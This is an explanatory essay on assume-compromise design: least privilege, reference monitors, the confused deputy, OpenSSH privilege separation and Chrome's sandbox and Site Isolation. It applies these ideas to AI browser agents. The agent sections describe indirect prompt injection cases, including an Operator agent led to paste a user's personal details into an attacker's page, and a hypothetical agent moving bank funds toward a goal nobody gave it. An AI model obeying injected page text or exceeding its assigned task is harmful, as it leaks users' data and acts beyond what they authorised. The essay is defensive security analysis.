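# Assume-compromise design in browser and operating-system security as a model for AI agents

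## What it means to assume that a component is compromised

In assume-compromise design, engineers suppose that an attacker has taken control of a chosen component and build the rest of the system to stay acceptably safe anyway. Web browsers are the most familiar example. In Google's Chrome, the renderer (the process that parses web pages and runs their scripts) works inside a sandbox, which is enforced from outside the renderer and restricts the files, networks and functions it can reach. A malicious page that takes over the renderer therefore gains much less than full control of the computer.

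Software companies now let AI models operate browsers and computers for people. These systems, called agents, read pages and files written by strangers, who can include text meant to trick them. Should developers assume that someone will eventually fool the model and restrict the agent accordingly, or should they focus on building a model that nobody can fool?

### Lowering the chance and limiting the damage

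Containment means limiting what a component can do, as opposed to making it less likely to go wrong. A bank makes theft by tellers less likely by checking their references before hiring them, and it limits what a thief can take by keeping little cash in each drawer. Only the second measure is containment. With an AI agent, training the model to ignore malicious instructions is like checking references, and keeping the user's passwords away from it is like keeping little cash in the drawer.

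In *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), security researchers from Google and several universities, argue that developers of agents have relied mainly on training models to be harmless and that this is not enough. They compare training a model to be always harmless to writing a program that is always harmless, and fifty years of trying to write such programs have not secured computers. They also argue that a guard that correctly refuses unauthorized requests 99% of the time leaves 1% for an attacker to exploit. If every attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker with a hundred attempts would get through at least once with probability 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Real attempts are not independent, which can make things worse, since an attacker can reuse wording that works.

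This doesn't settle how much containment an agent needs. Where little is at stake and attackers rarely succeed in tests, a designer might reasonably do without much of it. But the field's founding texts already treated perfect prevention as unrealistic for large systems. Saltzer and Schroeder argued in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) that security requires preventing every unauthorized use, and that proving this negative requires having considered every possible threat. In the tutorial's first part, *Basic Principles of Information Protection*, they noted that penetration exercises had defeated a large number of different general-purpose systems, including some whose designers had made security an important objective. Anderson wrote in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972), a report for the US Air Force, that a failed break-in would leave the security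 of the system unknown.

### Least privilege, complete mediation and the reference monitor

Saltzer and Schroeder drew up eight design principles, and two of them recur in nearly every system that confines a component. One is least privilege, which means that every program and user should work with the smallest set of permissions the job requires. They wrote that this principle "limits the damage that can result from an accident or error". They used an airline to explain why people need different permissions. A reservation agent may book and cancel seats for passengers whose names he can supply, but the airline may bar him from printing the passenger list so that police requests for it go to the right level of management.

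Complete mediation is the rule that "every access to every object must be checked for authority". The system needs a foolproof way to identify where each request came from. Reusing an earlier answer to save time is risky, because the permission may have been withdrawn since.

Two other principles in *Basic Principles of Information Protection* matter for agents. Under fail-safe defaults, a system refuses whatever nobody has expressly allowed. A mistake in such a system tends to block something legitimate, and people complain, whereas a mistake in a list of forbidden things lets an intruder in and may go unnoticed. Separation of privilege means that a lock needs two keys, held by different people or programs, so that a single accident or deception is not enough to open it. Requiring an agent to get its user's approval before it pays is a version of this.

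Something has to enforce these rules. The US standards institute NIST defines a computer's *trusted computing base (TCB)* as all the protection mechanisms, including hardware, firmware and software, that together enforce its security policy. More loosely, the TCB is whatever must work correctly for security to hold. On an ordinary computer, it includes the kernel, the core of the operating system, but not a photo viewer. A flaw in the viewer should leave other users' files safe, while a flaw in the kernel can expose all of them.

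Inside the trusted computing base sits the reference monitor, the check that every security-relevant request must pass and that permits or refuses it under a policy. When a program wants to open a file, for instance, the kernel looks up whether the user running it may read that file. Anderson described the idea for an Air Force that wanted people with different security clearances to share one machine. He therefore supposed that the malicious user was already inside, with a legitimate account and the ability to run any program he liked. Guarding the entrance is no help against such a person, so the defence has to lie in whatever controls the programs as they run. Anderson set three conditions for the mechanism that does the checking:

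- Nobody can tamper with it.
- The system always invokes it.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

He then checked a commercial operating system of the day, Honeywell's GCOS III, against these conditions. It suspended its memory checks while its supervisor was running, and its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were too many for anyone to examine in full.

### Origins and sites

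Browsers needed their own policy because one browser runs programs from thousands of strangers side by side. Their unit of trust is the origin. *The Web Origin Concept* (Barth, 2011) defines an origin as the combination of scheme, host and port, which are roughly the protocol, the full name of the server and the numbered channel on it. Pages loaded from example.com over encrypted HTTPS and over plain HTTP have different origins, as do pages from example.com and www.example.com. A site is broader than an origin. Google's developer guide *"Same-site" and "same-origin"*, on web.dev, defines it as the scheme plus the registered domain, so example.com and www.example.com belong to the same site if both use HTTPS.

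Under the same-origin policy, a script from one origin may not read data belonging to another. Browsers need this rule because of how they remember logins. After a user signs in, the website gives her browser a session cookie, a token that the browser attaches to later requests so that the website recognises her. As PortSwigger's *Same-origin policy (SOP)* explains, the browser attaches the cookie even when a page from somewhere else caused the request. Without the policy, a malicious page could use her login to fetch her webmail and read the reply.

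The policy has gaps, some of them deliberate. It generally forbids a page to read from another origin but lets it send there, because blocking all sending would also break ordinary links. It also does nothing to separate pages within one origin. Barth gave the example of a university that hosts every student's home page on one server. Those pages share an origin, so the browser does not protect a classmate's page from a prankster's. He advised designers against granting a privilege to one page while withholding it from another in the same origin, because the second page can usually obtain it anyway.

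### The confused deputy

A component can also do damage when no attacker controls it. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) gives an example, which Hardy calls nearly true, from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, in a directory named SYSX. To collect statistics on how customers used the programming language, its engineers gave the compiler permission to write files in that directory, where it kept a file called STAT. The company's billing records were also in SYSX, in a file called BILL. Customers could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one day a customer entered the name of the billing file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write in SYSX, and the debugging output replaced the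 billing records.

Hardy found it surprisingly hard to say who was to blame. The code that produced the debugging output was correct when it was written and became wrong later, when somebody added the licence. The compiler had some authority from the company and some from the customer, but could not specify which it was using for which file. The compiler was thus a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its legitimate authority for someone who lacks that authority.

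Least privilege alone would not have fixed this. If the engineers had narrowed the licence to the single file STAT, the billing records would have been safe, but a customer could still have typed STAT and wiped out the statistics. Tymshare first tried a command that let the compiler choose between its two authorities, but soon found that some programs needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which Saltzer and Schroeder had defined as unforgeable tickets that prove the holder's right to an object. With capabilities, customers give the compiler a ticket for the output file instead of its name, and they can't give it a ticket they don't have. The web mostly doesn't use capabilities. Barth acknowledged that browsers grant a script authority based on where it came from, regardless of which objects it was meant to handle, and that this can lead to vulnerabilities.

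### Browser agents and the single stream of text

A browser agent is an AI model that reads web pages and clicks, types and navigates for a user. It often works in the user's own browser, with her logins in place, because the errands people want done depend on them. In *AI Injection Attacks* (text/plain, 2025), Eric Lawrence, a browser security specialist at Microsoft, gave the example of an errand that combines booking a restaurant table, ordering flowers and emailing a reminder to one's wife. He wrote that an agent on an isolated machine with none of the user's data or credentials could do little harm, but it could not run that errand either.

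An agent in a logged-in browser sends the user's cookies with its requests, so websites treat its clicks as the user's. The same-origin policy gives little protection, because it restricts the scripts on a page, and the agent acts from the position of the person at the keyboard, who can read something in one tab and type it into another. Christodorescu and colleagues described an attack on OpenAI's Operator agent that worked this way. The user asked the agent to look into an issue on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. A link in the issue led to the attacker's page, and text there directed the agent to the settings page of a different website, where the user was logged in. The agent copied the user's personal details from the settings and pasted them into a box on the attacker's page.

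An agent can obey instructions on a web page because a language model receives its input as one sequence of text. That sequence includes the user's request, the pages the agent has read and the descriptions of the tools it may use, and nothing forces the model to treat one part as instructions and another as information. An indirect prompt injection is text that is placed in content an agent reads and that the agent takes for instructions.

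Lawrence compared this with an older problem in ordinary computers, which also keep programs and data in the same memory. Attackers learned to send data that the machine would run as a program. Processor makers responded with a feature that marks regions of memory as off limits for execution, and the processor enforces that restriction every time. A model trained to disregard instructions in web pages does so only with some probability, which depends on what the attacker puts in the page.

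A clean separation might not be desirable. Christodorescu and colleagues imagined an agent that has to summarize an issue in a software project, finds that it depends on another issue, and sensibly summarizes both. Text on a page has changed what the agent does, in a way the user wants. According to text/plain, blocking bad websites does not solve the problem either, because respectable ones carry comments and advertisements from strangers.

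Least privilege is harder to apply here than in the airline. When a user asks an agent to comment on issue 7745, Christodorescu and colleagues would let it access that issue, write in the comment box and touch nothing else in her session. If she then asks for a summary of the same issue, the agent needs different permissions. The developer of an ordinary app can settle its permissions in advance, but an agent's permissions have to depend on what the user has just typed, and by then its context may already contain text from an attacker.

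### A shopper and her agent

Suppose a shopper asks a browser agent to buy running shoes for at most $120. The browser is signed in to her mail, her bank and a shop.

In the mail attack, an attacker has hidden instructions in a customer review on the shop's website, where the agent can read them but she cannot see them. They direct the agent to open her mail and copy an email to another site. If the agent complies, it becomes a hijacked agent, one that follows an attacker's instructions instead of the user's. She needed confinement, which Saltzer and Schroeder defined as letting a borrowed program have access to data while ensuring that it cannot release the data. One way to get it is information-flow control, which labels data by source or sensitivity and enforces rules on where labelled data may go. An early example is ADEPT, a system cited in *Basic Principles of Information Protection*,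 which gave every new file the highest classification of anything that had gone into it.

The profile attack uses the same kind of hidden text to hijack the agent, this time making it copy her private address from her account settings into her public profile at the shop. Her address never leaves the site, so a rule about what may pass from one site to another does not stop the attack.

An agent can also go wrong with no attacker involved. It might order the wrong size, or pursue a goal that nobody gave it, for instance by moving money between a user's bank accounts to make sure that a payment clears. Least privilege also limits the harm in such cases, because an agent without access to the bank cannot move the money, whatever its reasons.

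In the fake shop, the agent finds a convincing catalogue, invented reviews and a pair of shoes for $95. It pays, and the shoes never arrive. The agent has been deceived, because it still pursues the user's goal but acts on false claims. Deception can be hard to distinguish from hijacking. In an attack named AI ClickFix, a web page walked an agent through copying a command and running it in a terminal, and Christodorescu and colleagues described that agent both as hijacked and as "socially engineered". It helps to ask whose goal the agent was serving. The shopper hadn't wanted the email copied, but she did want running shoes for under $120, and she would probably have approved the purchase if the agent had asked her. A reference monitor that enforced her spending limit on every payment would have allowed the $95 purchase.

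## OpenSSH and Chrome's 2008 sandbox

Engineers have had more success confining components that need less authority than a browser agent. An early example is OpenSSH, a program that lets people log in to a computer remotely. Its server, sshd, accepts connections from anyone, checks who is connecting, then gives that person a terminal on the machine.

sshd used to do all of this as the superuser, the Unix account that may do anything. It needed some of that power, for example to read the password database and to prove the machine's identity with a private key. But the process that held these powers also decoded every packet that strangers sent. One programming mistake in the decoding could give a stranger the whole machine before he had entered a password.

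### The monitor and the child

*Preventing Privilege Escalation* (Provos, Friedl and Honeyman, 2003) describes how they split sshd in two. A sandbox around the whole server would not have been enough, because sshd may open a terminal for Alice only after she logs in, and an outside sandbox cannot check whether she has. It would have to permit everything sshd might do for any logged-in user, and an attacker who took over sshd could do all of it too.

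Their version runs two processes for each connection. The monitor keeps the superuser's powers, while the child handles the network traffic and has no special powers. Before the child reads anything from the connection, it switches to an otherwise unused account and takes an empty directory as its entire file system, so it can't open the password database or any other file. When a step needs more authority, the child sends the monitor a request. A login by password goes like this:

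1. The child requests numbers for setting up the encryption, and the monitor reads them from a file.
2. The child sends a hash (a short cryptographic summary) of the values exchanged so far. The monitor signs it with the machine's private key, so that the user's computer can check that it has reached the right server. The child receives the signature but never the key.
3. The child sends the user name, and the monitor replies whether that user may log in.
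4. The child sends the password, and the monitor checks it and replies yes or no.

The monitor tracks which stage the login has reached and accepts only the requests that belong to that stage. Each of the first two requests works only once, and the monitor shuts down if it receives a request it doesn't allow. An attacker who controls the child can therefore try a password but can't make a wrong one count as correct.

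Once the user has logged in, the child has to act as that user, but Unix gives an unprivileged process no portable way to change its identity. So the child exports the state of the session, including the encryption keys and packet counters, and exits. The monitor starts a new process, which switches to the user's account and unpacks the state. The monitor doesn't unpack the state itself because corrupted data could harm it. If the user needs a terminal, the monitor opens one and passes the open file to the new process. The open file is the kind of capability Hardy recommended.

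### How much the split protected

After the split, 17,589 lines of code, or about 68% of the total including libraries from other projects, ran without special privileges. About three quarters of OpenSSH's own code lost its privileges, and the monitor took only 900 lines. Provos and colleagues roughly estimated that two thirds of new mistakes would no longer let an attacker gain privileges, assuming mistakes are spread evenly through the code. The estimate may be too low, because auditors can now concentrate on the third of the code that still has privileges and should find more of the mistakes there.

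Past bugs are better evidence than line counts. Provos and colleagues went through five that had let attackers become superuser:

- An integer overflow in a function that processed network packets worked for a stranger who had not logged in.
- So did an error in zlib, a compression library. Other people had written zlib, so no audit of OpenSSH's own source could have found it.
- A mistake in the code for challenge-response logins also needed no login.
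- Two mistakes, one in the channel code and one in the handling of Kerberos login tickets, let ordinary users promote themselves after logging in.

In the new design, all five flaws would have left the attacker with only the child process's privileges. The programmers built the separation before some of these flaws were known, so they cannot have designed it around those flaws.

To make the change, the programmers altered about 950 of the 44,000 existing lines of code and added about 3,000. On a laptop of the time, it lengthened an uncompressed login only slightly, from 0.767 to 0.774 seconds.

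An attacker who controls the child before login can still open connections to other machines on the local network, some of which may trust any request from the server's address. After login, the child has all the user's rights, so a bug at that stage exposes everything the user can reach. Provos and colleagues didn't count this as a loss, because a logged-in user can already run any command with those rights.

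The design also depends on the privileged part being correct. In 2024, the security company Qualys found a flaw that let strangers gain superuser access on many Linux systems in their default configuration. Unit 42, the research group of Palo Alto Networks, attributed this to sshd's privileged code running with full powers and no sandbox. Qualys's advisory (Openwall, 2024) also describes an attack on a much older version, the first in the Debian distribution with privilege separation on by default. The attack took about 10,000 tries on average.

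OpenSSH's maintainers have responded by dividing the server further. *Release 10.0* moved the login code into a separate program, so it shares no memory addresses with the code for the rest of the connection. *Release 10.4* (2026) added stricter checks on the data that passes between the separated processes. It also made sshd stop when it cannot switch on its Linux sandbox, whereas sshd had previously logged the error and continued. A month later, *release 10.5* (2026) noted a large number of bug reports from AI models or people using them. Because different people had found the same bug independently, the maintainers inferred that attackers could probably find such bugs too, and they decided to publish fixes more often. They also made sshd check whether it accepts a type of key before parsing the key, which leaves less code for someone who has not logged in to attack.

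### Dividing the browser

A web browser has the same problem as the old sshd on a larger scale, because it constantly processes files from strangers. In 2008, Internet Explorer 7, Firefox 3 and Safari 3.1 each ran as a single unit. A bug in the image-decoding code of Firefox or Safari could typically let an attacker do anything the user could do. Internet Explorer on Windows Vista had a protected mode that kept the browser from changing the user's files, but an attacker could still read and send them elsewhere.

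Google launched Chrome in 2008 with a different structure. Barth, Jackson and Reis (2008) likened it to the separation in sshd in *The Security Architecture of the Chromium Browser*, a paper on the open-source browser from which Google builds Chrome. They called Chrome's renderer the "rendering engine" and its browser process the "browser kernel", though the browser kernel is an ordinary program and not part of the operating system.

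The renderer parses HTML, decodes images, runs scripts and works out the layout of the page. The browser process stores cookies, history and passwords, connects to the network, and draws the window and address bar. When someone opens a news page, the work goes back and forth between them:

1. The browser process fetches the page and passes the unparsed HTML to a renderer.
2. The renderer parses it and finds that it needs pictures and scripts. It sends requests for these to the browser process, which checks each address and fetches the file.
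3. The renderer draws the finished page into a bitmap, a plain grid of coloured dots, in memory.
4. The browser process copies the bitmap into the part of the window reserved for pages, so a compromised renderer cannot paint a false address bar. (The first beta had a gap here, because the function for drawing drop-down menus could draw anywhere on the screen.)
5. When the user types, Windows delivers the keystrokes to the browser process, which forwards them only if the cursor is in the page. What she types into the address bar never reaches the renderer.

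A compromised renderer could skip these steps if it could open files itself, so the sandbox prevents that. Every Windows process has an access token, which works like an ID card, and Windows checks it when the process tries to open a file. According to Chromium's *A new approach to browser security* (2008), Chrome removes the privileges from the renderer's token and makes Windows run a second check against a list containing only the NULL user. Nobody grants the NULL user permission for anything, so the second check always fails.

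The screen, keyboard and mouse have no such checks, so Chrome runs its renderers on a separate, invisible desktop, where they cannot watch the user's screen or record her typing. Another Windows feature, the job object, blocks their access to the clipboard and limits their ability to start other programs.

The browser engine needed changes to run in the sandbox. For example, it used to load fonts from the system's font folder, which the sandbox blocks. *Browser Security* (Reis, Barth and Pizano, 2009) describes how the browser process loads a font instead, so that the renderer can read it from a memory cache that Windows shares between programs. *Sandbox*, a current Chromium design document, includes the rule "Assume sandboxed code is malicious code". Chromium's engineers treat a renderer as compromised from a few steps after it starts, since an attack could come with the first outside input.

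The sandbox relies on Windows' own access checks, so a flaw in those checks lets an attacker out. It also did not protect files on most USB sticks in 2008. These used FAT32, an older file system that doesn't record who may read each file, so Windows had no permissions to check.

### The renderer as a black box

The browser process sends HTML to the renderer, receives bitmaps back and applies simple rules to the renderer's requests, without inspecting the renderer's internal workings. Any renderer may request an ordinary web address, but almost none may request a "file:" address, which points to a document on the user's own disk. If the user opens such a document, Chrome gives it a separate renderer.

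Barth and colleagues chose simple rules to keep the checking code simple. As a result, the browser process could not enforce the same-origin policy, and the renderer had to do that alone. Many pages show pictures from other websites, and to the browser process, a request for such a picture looks the same as a request that an attacker's code makes to read the user's bank page. The browser process could stop the attack by refusing all requests from one site to another, but that would also block the pictures. An earlier research browser, DarpaBrowser, limited its engine more tightly by letting it open only the addresses that appeared as links on the page, but websites that use scripts to move the user to a new page did not work in it.

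Chrome is stricter about uploads, because a renderer that could upload any file could steal any file. Webmail still has to be able to attach files, so when the user clicks the upload button, the browser process shows a file picker and records her choice. That renderer may then upload only that file. Picking the file grants the permission, so Chrome doesn't need to ask for confirmation. The permission is still loose in one respect, because it covers every site that the renderer handles for as long as it runs.

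Downloads go to one designated folder, and the browser process blocks certain file names that Windows treats specially. Otherwise a compromised renderer could use the download function to save a file that gives it more privileges.

### Why the sandbox decodes a site's icon

Chrome shows a website's icon next to the page's title, in a part of the window that the browser process draws. Chrome's engineers had a renderer decode the icon, although it would have been simpler for the browser process to do so. The browser process fetches the icon and sends it, still encoded, to a renderer. The renderer decodes it and returns an uncompressed bitmap, which the browser process copies to the screen.

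Chrome decodes website icons in a renderer because image decoders are complicated and have often had bugs. If the browser process decoded them, an attacker who knew of a decoder bug could put a malformed icon on his website and take over the part of Chrome that holds the passwords. With the decoding done in a renderer, he takes over that renderer and can send the browser process only a grid of pixels. Copying pixels requires almost no interpretation, so the copying code has little to exploit.

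Chromium's engineers later turned this into a general rule. *The Rule Of 2* tells programmers to combine at most two of three things: untrustworthy input, a programming language that permits memory errors, and high privilege. For example, a sandboxed process should convert a PNG image into a simple bitmap and pass only the bitmap to a more privileged process. In *Chromium Docs*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) noted that the rule is similar to his own warning about the "lethal trifecta" in AI agents, which is access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out.

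The 2008 design made an exception for the network code, which parsed the headers of web responses and decompressed files inside the browser process. Doing that work in the renderer would have been slower and more complicated. Chrome's network code now has its own process, but *The Rule Of 2* notes that on Windows this process still handles untrustworthy data without a sandbox by default.

### The attacker Chrome was built for

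Barth and colleagues wrote down what they assumed the attacker could do. He owns a web address that is not yet on Chrome's list of malicious sites, a valid certificate and a server, which together cost about $5. He can get the user to visit, as an earlier study had attracted a quarter of a million people for about $50. He also knows an unpatched flaw that lets him run code of his choice in the browser. Because they assumed this flaw, the engineers had to plan for what happens after an attack on the renderer succeeds.

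Chrome's designers wanted to stop an attacker who had taken over the rendering engine from installing malware that persists after the user closes the browser, recording what the user types into other programs, or reading files on the user's disk. They considered these the most serious threats because an attacker who installs his own software is no longer bound by the browser's rules.

They also listed goals against which the architecture gave no extra protection:

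- **Phishing.** A dishonest site can pose as an honest one and collect the user's password. An attacker with a compromised renderer can even alter the window in which the honest site appears. Agents can fall for dishonest sites too, and Chrome's design does nothing about that.
- **Isolation between origins.** The attacker can act as any website. He can obtain the cookies for every site and read all the passwords saved in the browser.
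- **Firewall circumvention.** He can make the browser fetch pages from servers inside the user's company, which he could not reach from outside, and read them.
- **Flaws in websites.** If a website has a bug that lets strangers insert scripts into its pages, its owner has to fix it.

Many people now keep their mail, photographs and money on websites, so the second of these exclusions covers most of what they want to protect. A stolen cookie for a webmail account can be worth more than the files on the disk. In 2008 Google's engineers judged that fully separating websites from one another would break too many of them. They later addressed much of the problem with Site Isolation.

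### Counting other browsers' bugs

To test the design, Barth and colleagues collected every vulnerability patched in Internet Explorer, Firefox and Safari between July 2007 and July 2008, and asked where each one would have been if Chrome had contained it.

| Part of Chrome | All vulnerabilities | Those that let an attacker run any code |
|---|---|---|
| Renderer | 87 | 38 |
| Browser process | 33 | 11 |
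| Unclassified | 9 | 5 |
| Total | 129 | 54 |

The renderer would have contained 67% of all the vulnerabilities. The sandbox would have mitigated 38 of the 54 most dangerous ones, or about 70%. The design was not meant to prevent most of the other 49 in the renderer. One Firefox bug, for instance, let a website learn the address of the page the user had visited before.

Eight of the eleven dangerous bugs in the browser process came from poor checking of the values the browser passed to the operating system. In one case, a browser gave Windows a command to open another program without properly sanitizing the command's text. More sandboxing would not help much with these bugs, because some part of the browser has to call the operating system. Barth and colleagues concluded that they had already obtained most of the benefit a sandbox could give.

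The 70% figure needs some caution because it relies on counting published vulnerabilities, which Barth and colleagues acknowledged is an imperfect measure. A single Firefox entry often covered 20 or 30 bugs, and closed-source vendors did not have to list bugs they found themselves. The bugs also came from other browsers, and the researchers who sorted them were evaluating their own design, though they reported that the right category was nearly always obvious.

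The sandbox removed 70% of the usable flaws but probably prevented a smaller share of successful attacks, because an attacker needs only one flaw and can look where the sandbox doesn't help. It did make usable flaws harder to find.

The size of the trusted part is also a weakness. Chrome's browser process had about 700,000 lines of code, compared with a million in the renderer. A compromised renderer can reach the browser process only through a limited set of requests, so not all of that code is exposed to attack. But the browser process holds the passwords, and its code is far too large to meet Anderson's condition of complete testing.

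A bug that the engineers learned of after building the sandbox, but before the first public beta, tested the design more directly. The flaw was in the renderer's code for reading XML, a format for structured documents. An XML document can contain a reference that tells the reader to fetch another document and insert its text. The renderer passed on these requests without checking them, so an attacker's page could include the text of a page from someone else's site. The engineers wrote an attack to test this. When the reference pointed to a file on the user's disk, the browser process blocked the request. When it pointed to another website, the browser process fetched the page and the attacker could read it. The design kept a bug its builders had not known about from exposing the user's files, which was the harm they had set out to prevent, but it did not protect pages on other sites.

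Chrome never relied on its sandbox alone. Reis and colleagues described two other defences, installing security updates quickly and warning users about known malicious sites. Chrome checked for updates every five hours and installed them without interrupting the user. More recently, Chromium's engineers have put more effort into preventing bugs. Chromium's *Memory safety* notes that the architecture "has always been designed to assume that these bugs exist", but adds that Chromium is reaching the limits of sandboxing. *The Limits of Sandboxing and Next Steps*, a 2021 account by a Chrome security engineer, also recommends code that avoids memory errors, because Chromium was at or near the practical limit of privilege separation.

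### The plug-ins outside the sandbox

Much of the web in 2008 depended on plug-ins, third-party programs that ran inside web pages. The best known was Adobe's Flash Player, which people needed to watch YouTube videos. Chrome ran each plug-in in its own process, outside the sandbox and with the user's full privileges.

Flash Player would not have worked properly in the sandbox because it used the microphone and webcam and wrote to the disk, both to store its own cookies and to update itself. The engineers could not put plug-ins inside the renderers either, because plug-in makers expected only one copy of each plug-in to run in the whole browser. Chrome had an experimental option that sandboxed plug-ins, but Barth and colleagues warned that it could make them unstable and prevent them from updating.

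An attacker who knew of an unpatched bug in Flash Player could therefore install malware on a computer running Chrome, which was first on the engineers' list of things to prevent. The 70% figure doesn't reflect this risk because the survey covered bugs in browsers, not in Flash. The survey did include four bugs in ActiveX, Internet Explorer's plug-in system, but they were among the bugs it left unclassified.

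Reis and colleagues defended the compromise by arguing that people won't use a browser that fails on their favourite sites, and that a browser can't protect people who don't use it. The same concern shaped the whole design. The engineers ran 10,115 compatibility tests, of which Chrome passed 99%, and visited the 500 most popular websites by hand to fix whatever didn't work. Years later, the remaining plug-ins all moved into the sandbox after Google dropped support for NPAPI, the old plug-in interface, according to Chromium's *Sandbox FAQ*.

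### Work that needs almost no authority

Chrome could take so much away from the renderer because turning HTML into a picture is a calculation that requires hardly any authority. The *Sandbox FAQ* lists processor time and memory as the only resources that a sandboxed process can use freely, and the process's output is mostly a bitmap. The *FAQ* acknowledges that malware could attack the process at the other end of the channel if there is a bug, but argues that a simple message-passing system is much easier to get right than a web browser engine.

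Before login, the child process in OpenSSH can negotiate the encryption and pass on a password without being able to read any files. After login, the user wants to work with her own files, so the child has to have her rights, and the remaining protection only keeps it from becoming superuser. Flash Player needed the webcam and the disk to do what people wanted, so Chrome's engineers left it outside the sandbox. In each case, the engineers could remove only the authority that the component could do without. An agent that books a table, orders flowers and sends an email needs the user's accounts for nearly every step, whereas decoding an icon requires no such access.

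The 2008 renderer kept the power to request any web address as the user, which it needed because pages include pictures from other sites. Reis and colleagues acknowledged that each renderer had access to all of the user's cookies.

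## Chrome's Site Isolation

An attacker who took over one of Chrome's 2008 renderers could fetch any website's pages as the user. Often he didn't need to, because Chrome put pages from different websites in the same renderer. His page could open the user's webmail in a pop-up or an iframe (a page displayed inside another page), which would put her messages in the memory of a process he controlled.

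In *Site Isolation* (2019), Chrome engineers Reis, Moshchuk and Oskov noted that attacks on rendering engines were becoming more common as easier targets such as Flash and Java applets disappeared from the web. Google had been working for years on a browser that would keep each website in its own process. The work became urgent in 2018, after researchers disclosed a type of attack called Spectre.

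Processors save time by guessing which instructions a program will need next and running them early. If the guess is wrong, the processor throws the results away, but the discarded work leaves traces in the cache, a small store of recently used data. A script can find those traces by timing its own memory accesses, and use them to work out data it had no permission to read. This attack, called Spectre, let an ordinary script on a web page read the memory of its whole process, including any other website's pages there, even if the browser had no bugs. Browser makers couldn't simply patch the problem, because it came from a feature that makes processors fast.

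### Two attackers

Reis and colleagues planned for two attackers. The *renderer exploit attacker* knows a bug that lets him run his own code in the renderer. He can read everything in its memory and send forged messages to the browser process, such as a request for a bank's cookies that appears to come from the bank's page. The *memory disclosure attacker* uses an attack like Spectre. He can read the renderer's memory but can't forge messages.

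Keeping valuable data out of the attacker's process is enough to stop the memory disclosure attacker. To stop the renderer exploit attacker, the browser process must also deny the compromised renderer's requests for that data. Chrome introduced the two defences in that order. It enabled Site Isolation for desktop users in mid-2018 to defend against Spectre, and Chromium Blog's *Recent Site Isolation improvements* (2019) announced that the protection now also covered fully compromised renderers.

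The Chromium project's *Site Isolation* status page explains why its engineers expect attackers to take over renderers. Five successive releases of Chrome had 10, 5, 13, 13 and 15 potentially exploitable bugs in the renderer's components. The numbers held steady despite years of programmer training, automated testing and rewards for reporting bugs, and they include only reported bugs.

### One process per site

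When a user opens an address, the browser process works out which site it belongs to and assigns it a renderer locked to that site. One renderer can serve several tabs from the same site, but it never holds documents from two sites.

Earlier research browsers had separated origins, which are narrower than sites. Chrome's engineers chose sites because of an old feature, document.domain, which lets pages on different subdomains of a website act as the same origin and run scripts on each other. Up to 13.4% of page loads used it, and those pages would have broken if Chrome had put them in separate processes.

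Iframes required the most work. Rendering engines had always relied on all of a page's frames being in one process, but a news article might contain an advertisement from one site and a video from another. With Site Isolation, the advertisement and the video each run in their own renderer. The article's renderer holds only a proxy for each, which can pass along the few kinds of message the web allows between sites. Each renderer draws its own frames, and a separate process assembles the pictures, so the article's renderer can't copy what the other frames display.

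Nearly every feature that dealt with a whole page needed changes, including printing, spellchecking and screen readers. To search for a word in a page, the browser process now collects partial results from several renderers, and it must not reveal to one site whether the word appeared in another site's frame.

### Filtering what websites send

A page may include images, scripts and style sheets from other sites. An attacker can abuse this with an image tag that points to the user's inbox. Nothing appears on the page because the inbox isn't an image, but the user's messages are now in the renderer's memory, where the attacker can use Spectre to read them.

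Chrome's engineers introduced a filter called Cross-Origin Read Blocking (CORB) to prevent this. It runs outside the renderer and withholds another site's HTML, XML and JSON (a common data format), because a correctly built page has no reason to load those as images or scripts. But many websites label their files wrongly, and blocking a script labeled as HTML would break the pages that use it. So CORB reads the beginning of each file to confirm that it matches its label, and lets the file through if there is any doubt. It blocked less than 1% of responses, most of them without visible effect on the page, whereas going by the labels alone would have blocked 20%.

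CORB's mistakes therefore tend to expose data, which makes it an exception to the principle of fail-safe defaults. Websites can avoid the guesswork by sending sensitive files with a header that tells browsers to rely on the label.

### A request for another site's cookies

Suppose a user has her webmail open at mail.com and follows a link to evil.com, whose owner knows an unpatched bug in the renderer.

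1. The browser process works out that the new page belongs to evil.com, starts a renderer for it and records that this renderer is locked to evil.com.
2. The page exploits the bug. The attacker now runs his own code in the renderer, and the renderer's own security checks no longer restrict him.
3. He searches the renderer's memory for her mail.com cookies and finds none, because her webmail is in a different process.
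4. He sends the browser process a forged message that claims to come from mail.com and requests its cookies. The browser process ignores the claim and checks the lock it recorded in step 1. The renderer belongs to evil.com, so the request fails.
5. The browser process can also shut the renderer down. An uncompromised renderer checks its own requests before sending them, so an illegal request suggests that the renderer is compromised or malfunctioning.
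6. He tries to load her inbox as an image. CORB withholds the reply.
7. He puts mail.com in an iframe. Chrome loads it in a renderer locked to mail.com, which he doesn't control.

In 2008 the attacker would have succeeded at step 4. Now the browser process identifies the renderer by a fact it recorded itself, before the attacker could interfere. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation requires a foolproof way to identify the source of a request, and this record provides one.

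Engineers can also design the channel so that a renderer cannot make a false claim. Chromium's *Threat Model And Defenses Against Compromised Renderers* explains that Chrome gives a renderer a tool for handling cookies that works only for origins within its own site. An attacker who controls another site's renderer cannot even express a request for mail.com's cookies. The tool is in effect a capability in Hardy's sense.

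The attacker can still send requests to mail.com, even though he can't read the replies. Websites can mark a cookie as "SameSite", which tells browsers not to attach it to requests that come from other sites, but Chromium's threat model lists enforcing this rule against compromised renderers as unfinished. A request that deletes her mail or changes a setting might therefore work unless mail.com has another defence, such as a secret token in its pages that every genuine request must repeat. CORB protects the token if it appears only in the kinds of file that CORB blocks.

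### When the browser process believed the renderer

These checks work only if programmers apply them everywhere. *Site Isolation*, a 2019 conference talk by Oskov and Reis, described two bugs caused by missing checks. One was in IndexedDB, a database that websites can keep in the browser. The renderer filled in the origin in messages to the database, and the browser process didn't verify it, so a compromised renderer could name any website and read or delete its data. Chrome now ties each connection to an origin that the browser process determines.

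The other bug involved blob URLs, temporary addresses for data that a page has created. An attacker could lie about the origin of such an address to make Chrome load his page in the victim site's process and run his scripts as that site. Chrome checked these addresses but didn't compare the claimed origin with the renderer's lock. Google paid $8,000 for the report.

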